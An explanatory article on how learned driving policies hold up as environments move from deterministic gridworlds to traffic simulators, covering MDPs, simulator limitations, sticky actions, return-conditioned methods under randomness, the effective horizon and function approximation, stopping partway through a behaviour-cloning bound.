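# Robustness of learned driving policies to environment complexity, from gridworlds to traffic simulators

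## Gridworlds, traffic simulators and driving policies

A driving policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a vehicle observes to how hard it brakes or accelerates and how far it turns the wheel. Researchers mostly train such policies in simulation, because learning by trial and error takes far more driving than anyone could safely collect on real roads. Simulators range from grids of a few dozen cells to rendered towns with weather and pedestrians. Researchers often first try a new learning method in a gridworld, a toy environment made of cells, with few states and a few discrete actions. Gridworlds are usually deterministic, which means that a state and an action together fix the next state.

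If a method learns to drive in a gridworld without crashing, that is evidence that it can find a good policy when the problem is small, nothing is hidden and every action has the same effect each time. Traffic has none of these properties, so the result does not establish whether the method would work there. Robustness to environment complexity is the degree to which such a result still holds as the environment becomes more like traffic.

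### Driving as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually model a driving task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The transition function gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This probability is 1 for a single next state in a deterministic environment and is spread over several next states in a stochastic one. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

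A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Running it for $H$ steps produces a series of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

$$G = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). The best policy has the highest expected return from every state.

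A vehicle on a road rarely has access to the whole state. A parked van may hide a pedestrian, and no sensor measures another driver's intention to turn. The policy must then choose actions based on an observation, which is a partial description of the state, so the task is a partially observable MDP.

Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. The program acts, collects rewards and changes the policy so that actions with a high return become more likely, without being given the correct action. Driving research often uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then adjusts the network towards the actions that turned out better than expected. Its objective discourages large changes to the policy in any one update, which limits the damage from a single misleading batch.

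Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour instead of maximising a reward. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) trained a network on recordings of a person driving a simulated car with a physical steering wheel and pedals. The driver stayed below 60 km/h and tried to avoid collisions, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so the recordings contain no examples of stopping for a red light.

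### A road that fits in a table

In a simple example, the road is a grid of 3 lanes by 10 columns, with one other car on it. The policy drives the ego vehicle, which always stays in column 1, and column 10 is the farthest ahead. The other car is slower and gets one column closer at each step. The ego vehicle can keep its lane or move one lane left or right. The penalty is 10 for a crash, 1 for a lane change and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The run ends after a crash or once the other car has fallen behind.

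The state consists of the ego vehicle's lane (3 possibilities) and the other car's cell (30 possibilities), which makes 90 states. In three of them the two cars are already in the same cell, so the policy has to choose an action in the other 87.

If the other car is in the ego vehicle's lane, in column 5, changing lane at once gives a return of −1. Keeping the lane for three steps and changing when the other car is in column 2 gives $-0.9^3$, or about −0.73. Never changing gives $-10 \times 0.9^3$, about −7.3. Waiting until the last moment gives the highest return because the discount makes later penalties smaller. The same calculation applies to every other column, and the best policy is a table with 84 entries for "keep lane" and 3 for "change lane", one for each lane when the other car is directly ahead in column 2.

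Q-learning, a method that stores one estimated return for each pair of state and action, would find this table easily. Kiran and colleagues say that it reaches the best values if the table is discrete and every action in every state is tried repeatedly without limit. Here there are only 261 pairs to try. The table is exactly right for this road but leaves no safety margin, since it relies on every lane change succeeding and the car always moving one column.

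Five other cars instead of one would give up to $3 \times 30^5$ combinations, about 73 million, on the same thirty cells. A traffic simulator is much more complex. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, a set of tests for driving policies in the simulator PufferDrive. In these tests, a policy receives 7 numbers about the ego vehicle, 8 about each of the 31 nearest vehicles and 7 about each of 128 road segments, for a total of 7 + 248 + 896 = 1,151. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy picks one of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering values, so it has 91 possible actions, compared with 3 on the toy road. The number of inputs depends on the configuration. The default in Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide* is 1,848, which is higher mostly because it includes 232 road segments.

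No table can hold a policy for such inputs, because rounding each of the 1,151 numbers to just ten levels would produce $10^{1151}$ rows. Distelzweig and colleagues instead use a neural network with about 614,000 parameters. They trained it for $10^{11}$ agent steps, each of which moves one vehicle forward by 0.1 seconds. That is roughly 317 years of driving, simulated in about 20 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Even after this training, the network will almost never receive exactly the same input twice. Unlike a policy for the toy road, it therefore has to generalise from similar situations, and its behaviour in new ones depends on how well it does so.

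### Recorded traffic, reacting traffic and self-play

Tests of driving policies differ in whether the policy's actions affect what happens next. In open-loop evaluation they don't. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduces a benchmark that uses recorded driving to test planning programs, describes its open-loop task as mimicking a human driver. At each time step the program proposes a trajectory and the benchmark scores it, but the vehicle continues along the recorded path. In closed-loop evaluation the vehicle follows the proposed trajectory, and the program makes its next decision from wherever the vehicle ends up.

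The difference matters most for small errors. A policy that steers ten centimetres too far to the right at every step looks almost perfect in open-loop evaluation, because each step starts back on the human's path. In closed-loop evaluation, the errors add up and the policy drives onto the pavement within a few seconds. *nuPlan-R* (2025) argues that open-loop benchmarks cannot assess whether driving stays safe over a longer stretch, because they measure distance from a recorded trajectory and miss the interaction between the ego vehicle and its surroundings.

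A simulator that runs the ego vehicle in closed loop must also control the other cars. The simplest method is log replay, in which they repeat recorded trajectories and do not react to the ego vehicle. This reproduces human driving, but it stays realistic only while the ego vehicle does what the original driver did. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier, the recorded car behind may run into it. *NuPlan*, citing earlier work, attributes the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to non-reactive traffic. A collision count under log replay therefore includes collisions caused by the replay as well as those caused by the policy, unless the benchmark determines who was at fault.

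Reactive traffic responds to the ego vehicle. Most benchmarks produce it with a formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives the acceleration $\dot{v}$ of a car from its speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the rate $\Delta v$ at which it is closing that gap:

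$$\dot{v} = a\,\bigl[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\,\bigr], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The 1 in the brackets stands for full acceleration $a$ on an empty road. The term $(v/v_0)^\delta$ reduces that acceleration as the car nears its desired speed $v_0$, and a larger exponent $\delta$ makes the car hold full acceleration for longer. The last term, for braking, compares the gap the driver wants, $s^*$, with the actual gap. Because this ratio is squared, the term rises steeply once the car is too close. The wanted gap has three parts: a standstill distance $s_0$, a distance $vT$ that keeps the car $T$ seconds behind its leader, and an extra distance for closing in on the leader, which depends on the comfortable braking rate $b$.

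Distelzweig and colleagues set $a$ = 1 m/s², $b$ = 2 m/s², $v_0$ = 15 m/s, $s_0$ = 1 m, $T$ = 1.5 s and $\delta$ = 4. With these values, the desired gap for a car following another when both travel at 10 m/s is 16 m. The follower accelerates at 0.16 m/s² if the actual gap is 20 m and slows down at 0.20 m/s² if it is 16 m. If the car ahead is stationary and the follower is still travelling at 10 m/s, the desired gap grows to about 51 m, and the follower brakes at 0.85 m/s² when 40 m away.

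Treiber and colleagues built the model for a single lane, without randomness, and it avoids collisions by construction. Those choices were sensible for studying jams, but when the model is used to test a driving policy, the surrounding cars all drive safely and predictably. The formula also doesn't cover steering or a car arriving from the side, so simulators have to add rules for staying in lane.

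Another way to supply traffic is self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all or most of the vehicles. Each copy chooses actions from its own observation, as *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes. Every vehicle then contributes training experience, and there is only one network to train. However, the copies all share the policy's skill and quirks, and Distelzweig and colleagues report that policies trained this way collide more often in traffic unlike that used in training.

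### What the simulators include and leave out

A gridworld keeps the decision problem but leaves out vehicle dynamics, sensors and, usually, other drivers who react to the vehicle. Researchers can compute the best policy in a gridworld and compare the learned policy with it, which no traffic simulator allows.

Highway-env is a small simulator of motorway driving in which cars have continuous positions and speeds. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) groups it with simulators that use simple kinematics (equations of motion without tyres or friction) and reduce driving to high-level discrete choices or simplistic scenarios. A policy typically picks "change lane" or "go faster", and the simulator handles the steering.

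SUMO, in use since 2001, comes from traffic engineering. It models each vehicle individually across whole road networks, with traffic signals, pedestrians and some randomness in driver behaviour. Chen, Carley and colleagues (2023), in *Purpose in the Machine*, note that vehicles in SUMO change lanes instantly by default. This hardly affects queue lengths, but it removes most of what makes a lane change difficult for a driving policy. Flow, a reinforcement learning framework based on SUMO, also focuses on traffic flow.

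Chen and colleagues also compared SUMO with CityFlow, a faster simulator of the same type. They gave both the same road networks, routes and families of driver models, and still found differences in every quantity they measured, including speeds, travel times and queues. They tested only whether the error was above zero, which is a low bar because this kind of error cannot be negative. But the result suggests that two simulators that look interchangeable may still give a policy somewhat different environments.

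MetaDrive adds a physics engine that simulates chassis, wheels and friction. It also assembles new maps from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts, or imports maps from recorded data, and fills them with cars that either follow IDM or replay logged trajectories. Li and colleagues gave up photorealistic images for speed, and the simulator runs at up to 300 frames per second on an ordinary computer.

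*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an urban simulator with configurable sensors, weather and lighting, in which a policy can drive from camera images. The original version had two towns, so researchers could train a policy in one and test it in the other. Photorealistic simulators are slow, however, and *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) considers their throughput too low for large-scale reinforcement learning. CARLA's background traffic is also less realistic than its images, because it follows rules with adjustable parameters. *nuPlan-R* classes it with IDM traffic.

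NuPlan is built from 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities, and its main purpose is to evaluate planning programs. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes its two closed-loop settings, log replay and IDM traffic, the second of which allows limited interaction with the ego vehicle. The streets and starting positions are real, and so are the sensor data along the recorded path. NuPlan does not generate new camera images when the ego vehicle leaves that path, so the benchmark suits programs that plan from object positions better than programs that drive from camera images.

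Waymax, GPUDrive and PufferDrive also start from recordings, using the over 100,000 short traffic scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. All three leave out the images and represent the world as objects and road geometry. *Waymax* (2023) presents a simulator that runs on hardware accelerators and controls many vehicles at once. The simulator is also differentiable, so a training program can calculate how a small change in an action would alter the outcome. It includes log replay and IDM traffic.

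Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) built *GPUDrive*, a driving simulator that runs at more than a million steps per second, and they list its limitations. Every object is a box of fixed height, and no cars are controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The simulator also does not properly represent lanes, so it is hard to define a reward for staying in the middle of one. About 2% of the goals are unreachable because the dataset labels some passable points, such as the exit of a car park, as road edge.

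PufferDrive is a faster rebuild of GPUDrive. GPUDrive's figure of a million steps per second covers simulation alone. With learning included, *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 50,000 steps per second for GPUDrive and 320,000 for PufferDrive on one consumer graphics card. Version 2.0 has no traffic lights and cannot represent overpasses.

These environments do not form a single scale from simple to realistic. Moving from PufferDrive to CARLA adds cameras and traffic lights, but it loses most of the simulation speed and may replace negotiating opponents with ones that follow a formula. A report that a policy also works in a harder simulator therefore means little unless the reader knows what became harder.

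### Five changes at once

The method that solved the toy road faces several new difficulties in MetaDrive. Wheel friction can vary between episodes, and if the policy has no measurement of it, the same steering command can have different outcomes in what looks like the same situation. Positions, speeds and controls are continuous, so a table no longer works. The other cars respond to the ego vehicle, and a new episode may bring a road layout that never occurred in training. A reward that penalizes crashes and lane changes covered everything that mattered on the toy road, but in MetaDrive it is only a crude approximation of good driving, which also involves giving way, keeping a sensible speed and keeping passengers comfortable.

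Moving from a gridworld to a traffic simulator introduces chance, continuity, reacting road users, new situations and an imperfect reward all at once. If the policy then crashes, we cannot tell from the crash rate alone which of the five was responsible, or whether two of them combined to cause it.

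## When the same action can have different outcomes

Chance is the easiest of the five to study separately, because researchers can add it to a gridworld without changing anything else. If every run on the toy road starts with the other car in column 5 of the ego vehicle's lane, the sequence "keep, keep, keep, change" always gives the best possible return, −0.73. A program that has stored these four actions can achieve this return without observing the road.

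Now suppose that a quarter of all lane changes fail and leave the ego vehicle in its lane without a penalty. The stored sequence makes its only attempt at the last moment, so one run in four ends in a crash. Its expected return falls to $0.9^3 \times (0.75 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times (-10))$, or about −2.37. The best policy now starts changing lane when the other car is in column 4 and tries again only after a failed attempt, so unlike the stored sequence, it has to observe the road. It crashes in one run in 64 and has an expected return of about −0.97.

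Much of what looks like chance in traffic comes from information the policy doesn't have, such as another driver's decision to brake. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark that adds randomness to four Atari games, includes missing state information as one of its five types of randomness. The others include noise in the actions and random events that don't depend on the actions.

### Memorised games

The clearest evidence on memorised sequences comes from video games. The Arcade Learning Environment tests learning programs on dozens of Atari 2600 games. The console had no source of random numbers, so each game starts in the same state and the same joystick moves always lead to the same score. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) measured how well a program could do by exploiting this predictability.

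Their program, the Brute, stores every sequence of actions and images it has encountered in a tree, along with the rewards that followed. In a deterministic game, the actions determine the images, so the images add no information, and one visit to a branch is enough to establish its value. The Brute replays the best branch found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison with a different scoring protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

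Machado and colleagues then introduced sticky actions. At each step, the environment ignores the chosen action $a$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the previous one:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25, so a new action takes effect immediately three times out of four and is delayed by two or more steps one time in sixteen. They compared the Brute with two reinforcement learning methods: Sarsa(λ), which used hand-designed image features, and the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. Each method played 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 games.

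| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), no noise | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

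Without noise, the Brute scored higher than DQN and Sarsa(λ) in Asterix and Space Invaders. Adding noise through sticky actions cut its scores in those games by 96% and 90%. DQN lost 11% in Asterix and at most 3% in the other four games, and Sarsa(λ) lost between 1% and 19%. The same noise can affect methods very differently, so it can reverse their ranking from the deterministic games.

Each method in this experiment also trained with the noise it faced in the test. The scores therefore show that DQN can learn in a noisy game, but not that a policy it learned in a deterministic game would survive noise it first met in testing. An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing this. It compared two versions of a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm across 61 games. The version that relied on memorisation did much worse under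 several mild forms of randomness. The version trained with random perturbations held up better, but scored lower when there was no noise.

Random starting positions do not reliably prevent memorisation. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still perform well with them, because everything after the first state is deterministic and the program can memorise one sequence per start. The same reasoning applies to a driving test that replays a fixed set of recorded scenes from fixed starting points. Replacing actions with random ones prevents memorisation, but it also punishes good play in games where one wrong move is fatal. Sticky actions are milder, because a policy that observes the current state can correct course at the next step.

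### Policies that copy lucky runs

A method can use new observations of the road at every step and still depend on determinism. Decision Transformer, a 2021 method for offline reinforcement learning, is one example. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and does not drive during training. Decision Transformer trains a network to predict the recorded driver's action from the situation and the return that the run went on to achieve. To use the policy, the designer enters a high target return, and the network outputs the action that usually came before such a return. Such policies are called return-conditioned.

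Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car and can either keep its speed or brake. The car ahead stops suddenly with probability 0.1. Keeping speed earns −100 if it does and 10 if it doesn't, for an average of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$. Braking always earns 5, so it is the better action.

The training data contain 500 runs of each action. Of the runs that kept speed, 450 returned 10 and 50 returned −100. All 500 braking runs returned 5. The designer asks for the highest return in the data, which is 10, and the network has learned the following probability of keeping speed:

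$$p(\text{keep} \mid 10) = \frac{p(\text{keep})\,p(10 \mid \text{keep})}{p(\text{keep})\,p(10 \mid \text{keep}) + p(\text{brake})\,p(10 \mid \text{brake})} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

The policy always keeps its speed and earns −1 on average. More data would not help, because the second term in the denominator stays at zero for any number of runs. A method that compared the average returns of the two actions would choose to brake.

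If the car ahead never stops suddenly, keeping speed always earns 10 and is the correct choice. The runs that returned 10 look identical in the two worlds. Only the crashes differ, and because they return −100, they have no influence on a policy whose target is 10. This method would get a perfect score in a deterministic gridworld, so testing it there would not reveal the problem.

How likely a stop must be before keeping speed is the wrong choice depends on the rewards. If the car ahead stops with probability $p$, keeping speed earns $10 - 110p$ on average, which is more than 5 as long as $p$ is below about 4.5%. The designer could make the policy brake by setting the target to 5, but that requires knowing in advance that 5 is the best average available, which is what the training was meant to find out.

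Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the failure with a gambling task that has three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half of the time but averages −2.5 overall. With unlimited data, a network trained on randomly chosen actions and given a target of 1 takes this gamble a third of the time and the safe action two thirds of the time, for an average reward of −0.17.

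They also proved that a return-conditioned policy reaches its target reliably if and only if restricting the data to the runs that reached the target leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. The car-following example violates this condition because the car ahead stops in 10% of all runs that kept speed, but in none of those that returned 10. The policy has in effect trained on data in which the car ahead never stops.

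Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each run with an average. It sorts the runs into groups so that knowing a run's group does not help predict the random events in it, then labels each run with its group's average return and trains the policy on those labels. In the car-following example, runs that kept speed would form one group with the label −1 and braking runs another with the label 5, so a policy given the highest label as its target would brake.

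On the gambling task, where the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 1.0 and Decision Transformer scored −0.02. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER reached the winning tile in 81% of games and Decision Transformer in 57%. Increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of the five million frames did not improve the return-conditioned policy. Conservative Q-Learning, an offline method that estimates the value of each action, also scored 1.0 on the gambling task and won 70% of the games of 2048. ESPER's grouping may fail if the program cannot learn a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves.

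According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that return-conditioned methods find the best policy only under stricter conditions than methods that estimate values, including nearly deterministic dynamics. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl and Szehr (2025) proved that return-conditioned and related policies come close to the best behaviour if the environment is close enough to deterministic. The two results are compatible, and the car-following example fits both, since the policy conditioned on a return of 10 still makes the right choice when the chance of a sudden stop is 1%.

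Copying good runs can also improve on the policy that collected the data, even when luck affects the outcome. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses copying as this kind of improvement. If the only goal in the car-following example is to avoid a crash, 95% of the recorded runs succeed. Braking succeeds more often, so copying the successful runs raises the share of braking from 50% to about 53% and the success rate to 95.3%. Copying becomes a problem when the target is a return that only the risky action can produce.

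### Separating the driver's choices from the traffic's

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same problem in driving. In their toy task, the ego vehicle follows another car along a straight line for ten seconds. Half the time, the car ahead brakes as late as it can to stop just before the 70-metre mark. The other half, it speeds up and keeps going. Nothing the ego vehicle can observe beforehand indicates which will happen. The reward is the distance travelled, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. The training data are about 100,000 steps by IDM controllers that ranged from cautious to aggressive enough to crash.

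When its target was the highest return in the data, Decision Transformer crashed every time the car ahead braked. When the target was the average return of the best IDM controller, it never crashed but was too cautious on a clear road. The researchers tried twelve targets before finding one that worked well, at 86% of the maximum, and they describe that value as quite arbitrary.

Trajectory Transformer, a related method, predicts actions and traffic together as one sequence and searches for the sequence with the highest return. The search therefore selects the other car's behaviour along with the actions, as if it controlled both. With a more aggressive search than the default, the method crashed in about 8% of runs because it sometimes selected a future in which both cars continued at full speed.

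Villaflor and colleagues' own method, SPLT Transformer, trains two separate networks. One generates possible ways for the ego vehicle to drive, and the other generates possible ways for the surroundings to respond. In the toy task there are eight ways of driving and four responses, so the program predicts the return $\hat{R}_{ij}$ of all 32 combinations. It then picks the way of driving $i$ whose worst response $j$ is least bad:

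$$\max_i \min_j \hat{R}_{ij}$$

The program takes the first action, then repeats the procedure at the next step. In the car-following example, the worst outcome is −100 for keeping speed and 5 for braking, so the program would brake.

The researchers also tested the methods on two CARLA benchmarks. For NoCrash, they trained on about 300,000 steps of driving by CARLA autopilots in one town and tested on 25 routes with dense traffic in another. Leaderboard is harder and includes lane changes and motorways. Its score combines route completion, collisions and traffic violations. All methods received object distances and speeds directly from the simulator instead of camera images.

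| Method | Toy task: average return | Toy task: runs without a crash | NoCrash: successful runs | Leaderboard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return as target | 28.5 | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned target | 73.4 | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 |
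| Imitation learning | 58.0 | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 |
| Implicit Q-Learning | 68.9 | 100% | 99.0% | 66.5 |
| Controller from the training data | 78.6 | 100% | 100% | 70.1 |

The toy task shows that the choice of worst case matters. When the researchers replaced the minimum in the formula with a maximum and kept the same two networks, the average return fell from 78.5 to 46.6 and the ego vehicle crashed in 31% of runs.

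The evidence from CARLA is weaker. Each figure comes from three training runs, and with the highest target, Decision Transformer's results had standard deviations of 7 points on NoCrash and 13 on Leaderboard, so its gap to SPLT Transformer could be noise. On Leaderboard it had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre than SPLT Transformer (1.7 compared with 1.9). With a tuned target it did about as well as SPLT Transformer on both benchmarks, although tuning requires test drives, which offline training is supposed to avoid. Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates values and has no target return, had the highest success rate of the learned policies on NoCrash. A failure that affected half the runs in the toy task made a difference of only a few percentage points in a full simulator, perhaps because the toy task was built around the one event that exposes it.

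Planning for the worst case ignores how likely each outcome is, so in the car-following example the program would brake even if the car ahead stopped only once in a million runs. It also protects only against outcomes that the second network generates. If that network never predicts a sudden stop, the program takes the minimum over harmless outcomes and keeps its speed.

Recent tests suggest that this is a problem for world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond. *STORI* found that such models systematically underestimate how much outcomes vary and struggle when noise changes the actions. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), the driving model Vista had to predict what would happen if a vehicle kept moving towards a crossing pedestrian dummy. It predicted that the dummy would stay at about the same distance, which made the dangerous action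 look safe. Another model, NWM, predicted from the same observation that the gap would close. The paper attributes such errors to survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from learning mostly from cases that ended well.

Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*. They replaced the return of the whole run with the return over a shorter stretch, which depends less on later chance events in the surroundings. Their policy also estimates uncertainty as it drives and plans more cautiously when uncertainty is high. They report better results than earlier methods in a range of simulated driving scenarios.

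### The effective horizon

These examples explain why particular methods fail. Two more general questions are what makes an environment easy for reinforcement learning, and whether the answer still holds when outcomes depend on chance. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied the first question in deterministic environments in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They chose these environments partly because a program can learn a sequence of actions in them without having to generalise between states.

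With $A$ actions and $T$ steps, there are $A^T$ possible action sequences. In the worst case, only one of them earns a reward, and a program may have to try almost half of them to have an even chance of finding it, which is impractical for long episodes. Yet PPO and DQN often succeed after a few million steps. To explain this, the researchers analysed a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). From the current state, it tries every sequence of $k$ actions, continues each one with random actions to the end of the episode, and repeats this $m$ times. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return and moves on to the next step.

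GORP needs $T^2 A^k m$ steps in total, which equals $T^2 A^{k + \log_A m}$. The effective horizon $H$ is the exponent of $A$ for the best choice of $k$:

$$H = \min_k \,(k + \log_A m_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Roughly, $H$ is the number of steps a program must plan ahead thoroughly before it can judge the rest by taking random actions. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, $H$ is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with $10^{25}$ in the worst case. PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

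The researchers tested the idea on 155 deterministic environments, made up of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 gridworlds. All were small enough for a program to list every state. In 104 of them, an action that is best when all later actions are random is also best when all later actions are optimal, so planning one step ahead is enough. PPO found the best policy in 80 of these 104 (77%), but only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

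The effective horizon also predicted how long learning would take. The rank correlation between its bound and the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. The effective horizon bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed within five million steps in 86% of environments, against 75% for the best earlier bound. For DQN, the two figures were nearly equal, at 86% and 85%.

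The definition depends on determinism, because GORP has to return to exactly the same state again and again to compare actions, and its result is a fixed sequence. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore replaced it with an algorithm called SQIRL. It also explores with random actions, but it trains a neural network to estimate the average return of each action from many different states. Its result is a policy that responds to the state it is in. They also redefined the effective horizon without reference to GORP:

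$$\bar{H} = \min_k \,\bigl[\,k + \log_A (1/\Delta_k^2)\,\bigr]$$

$\Delta_k$ is the smallest difference, across all states, between the estimated returns of the best and next best actions after planning $k$ steps ahead, with total returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The minimum over $k$ includes only values for which choosing the action with the highest estimate is optimal. If the difference is a tenth as large, the program needs about a hundred times as much experience to tell the two actions apart.

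The follow-up study added 25% sticky actions to the same 155 environments. In more than half of them, planning one step ahead was still enough to get at least 95% of the best possible return, so the property that made the deterministic versions easy often remained. However, GORP solved only 26 of the 155 environments with sticky actions, although it had been faster than DQN in more than half of the deterministic versions. SQIRL solved 69, DQN 76 and PPO 96.

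PPO's count of 96 is almost the same as its 95 in the deterministic study, while DQN's fell from 117. The two studies used different set-ups, so the counts do not precisely measure how much randomness hurt either method. SQIRL's result also benefited from separate tuning for each environment. The gap between GORP and PPO is still too large for such differences to explain. Both explore by taking random actions, but GORP produces a list of actions, while PPO produces a network that chooses each action from its observations.

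## When positions and controls become continuous

Even with random events, a gridworld has few enough states to list, but a road with continuous positions does not. If four numbers describe each vehicle (position along the road, position across it, speed and heading), ten vehicles need 40 numbers. Dividing each number's range into ten bins produces $10^{40}$ states. A computer that visited a billion new states every second would need about $3 \times 10^{23}$ years to reach them all.

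These bins are still too coarse to drive with. On a 100-metre stretch of road, each one is 10 metres long, more than two car lengths. Halving the width of every bin would multiply the number of states by $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

Coarse bins also hide information. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves 1 metre per 0.1-second step, so it enters a new 10-metre bin once every ten steps. A program that receives only the bin cannot predict which step that will be, so a deterministic road looks random to it. The Markov assumption also fails, because the next bin depends on how long the car has been in the current one.

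### From a table to a network

Q-learning would solve the toy road by filling in a table of estimated returns, $Q(s,a)$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The bracket is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. For the estimates to converge to the best values, the program must try every action in every state without limit, the rewards must be bounded, and $\gamma$ must be below 1. The step sizes must also shrink fast enough for random fluctuations to average out, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the program can eventually correct any early error.

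The proof also relies on the table. Every state-action pair has its own entry, so correcting one estimate leaves the others unchanged. Each update moves an entry towards a target whose expected error is at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the table, so the largest error shrinks over time.

A neural network's estimates share parameters instead of having separate entries, so an update for one situation changes the estimates for others, including the one used as the target. A standard textbook example has one parameter, $w$, and estimates the value of state 1 as $w$ and state 2 as $2w$. State 1 leads to state 2, the run then ends, and there are no rewards, so the correct value of $w$ is 0. Training on the step out of state 1 changes $w$ by $\alpha(0.9 \times 2w - w) = 0.8\alpha w$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, every update increases a nonzero $w$ by 8%, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200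 times its starting value.

If the program trains equally often on the step out of state 2, $w$ shrinks to zero, the correct value. So whether learning succeeds depends on how often each situation occurs in the training data, which doesn't matter for a table as long as every pair keeps recurring.

The theorem that explains success on the toy road no longer applies in a traffic simulator, so evidence that learning works there has to come from tests in the simulator. Learning can still succeed without the theorem's guarantee, as it did when DQN learned to play noisy Atari games without a table.

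Continuous controls also cause a difficulty because the update needs the action with the highest estimate. On the toy road, the program finds it by comparing three numbers. With a continuous steering angle, there are infinitely many estimates to compare, so the program has to search for the maximum or use a method that doesn't need one, such as PPO. In PPO, the network can output an average steering angle and a spread, and the program draws the action from that distribution.

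### Copying errors that add up

Imitation learning avoids estimating returns. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Unlike in image labelling, each prediction affects the next input. A wrong steering command can take the car somewhere the expert never was, where the network has no examples to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

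Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations from the expert's own driving. Over $T$ steps, its expected total cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

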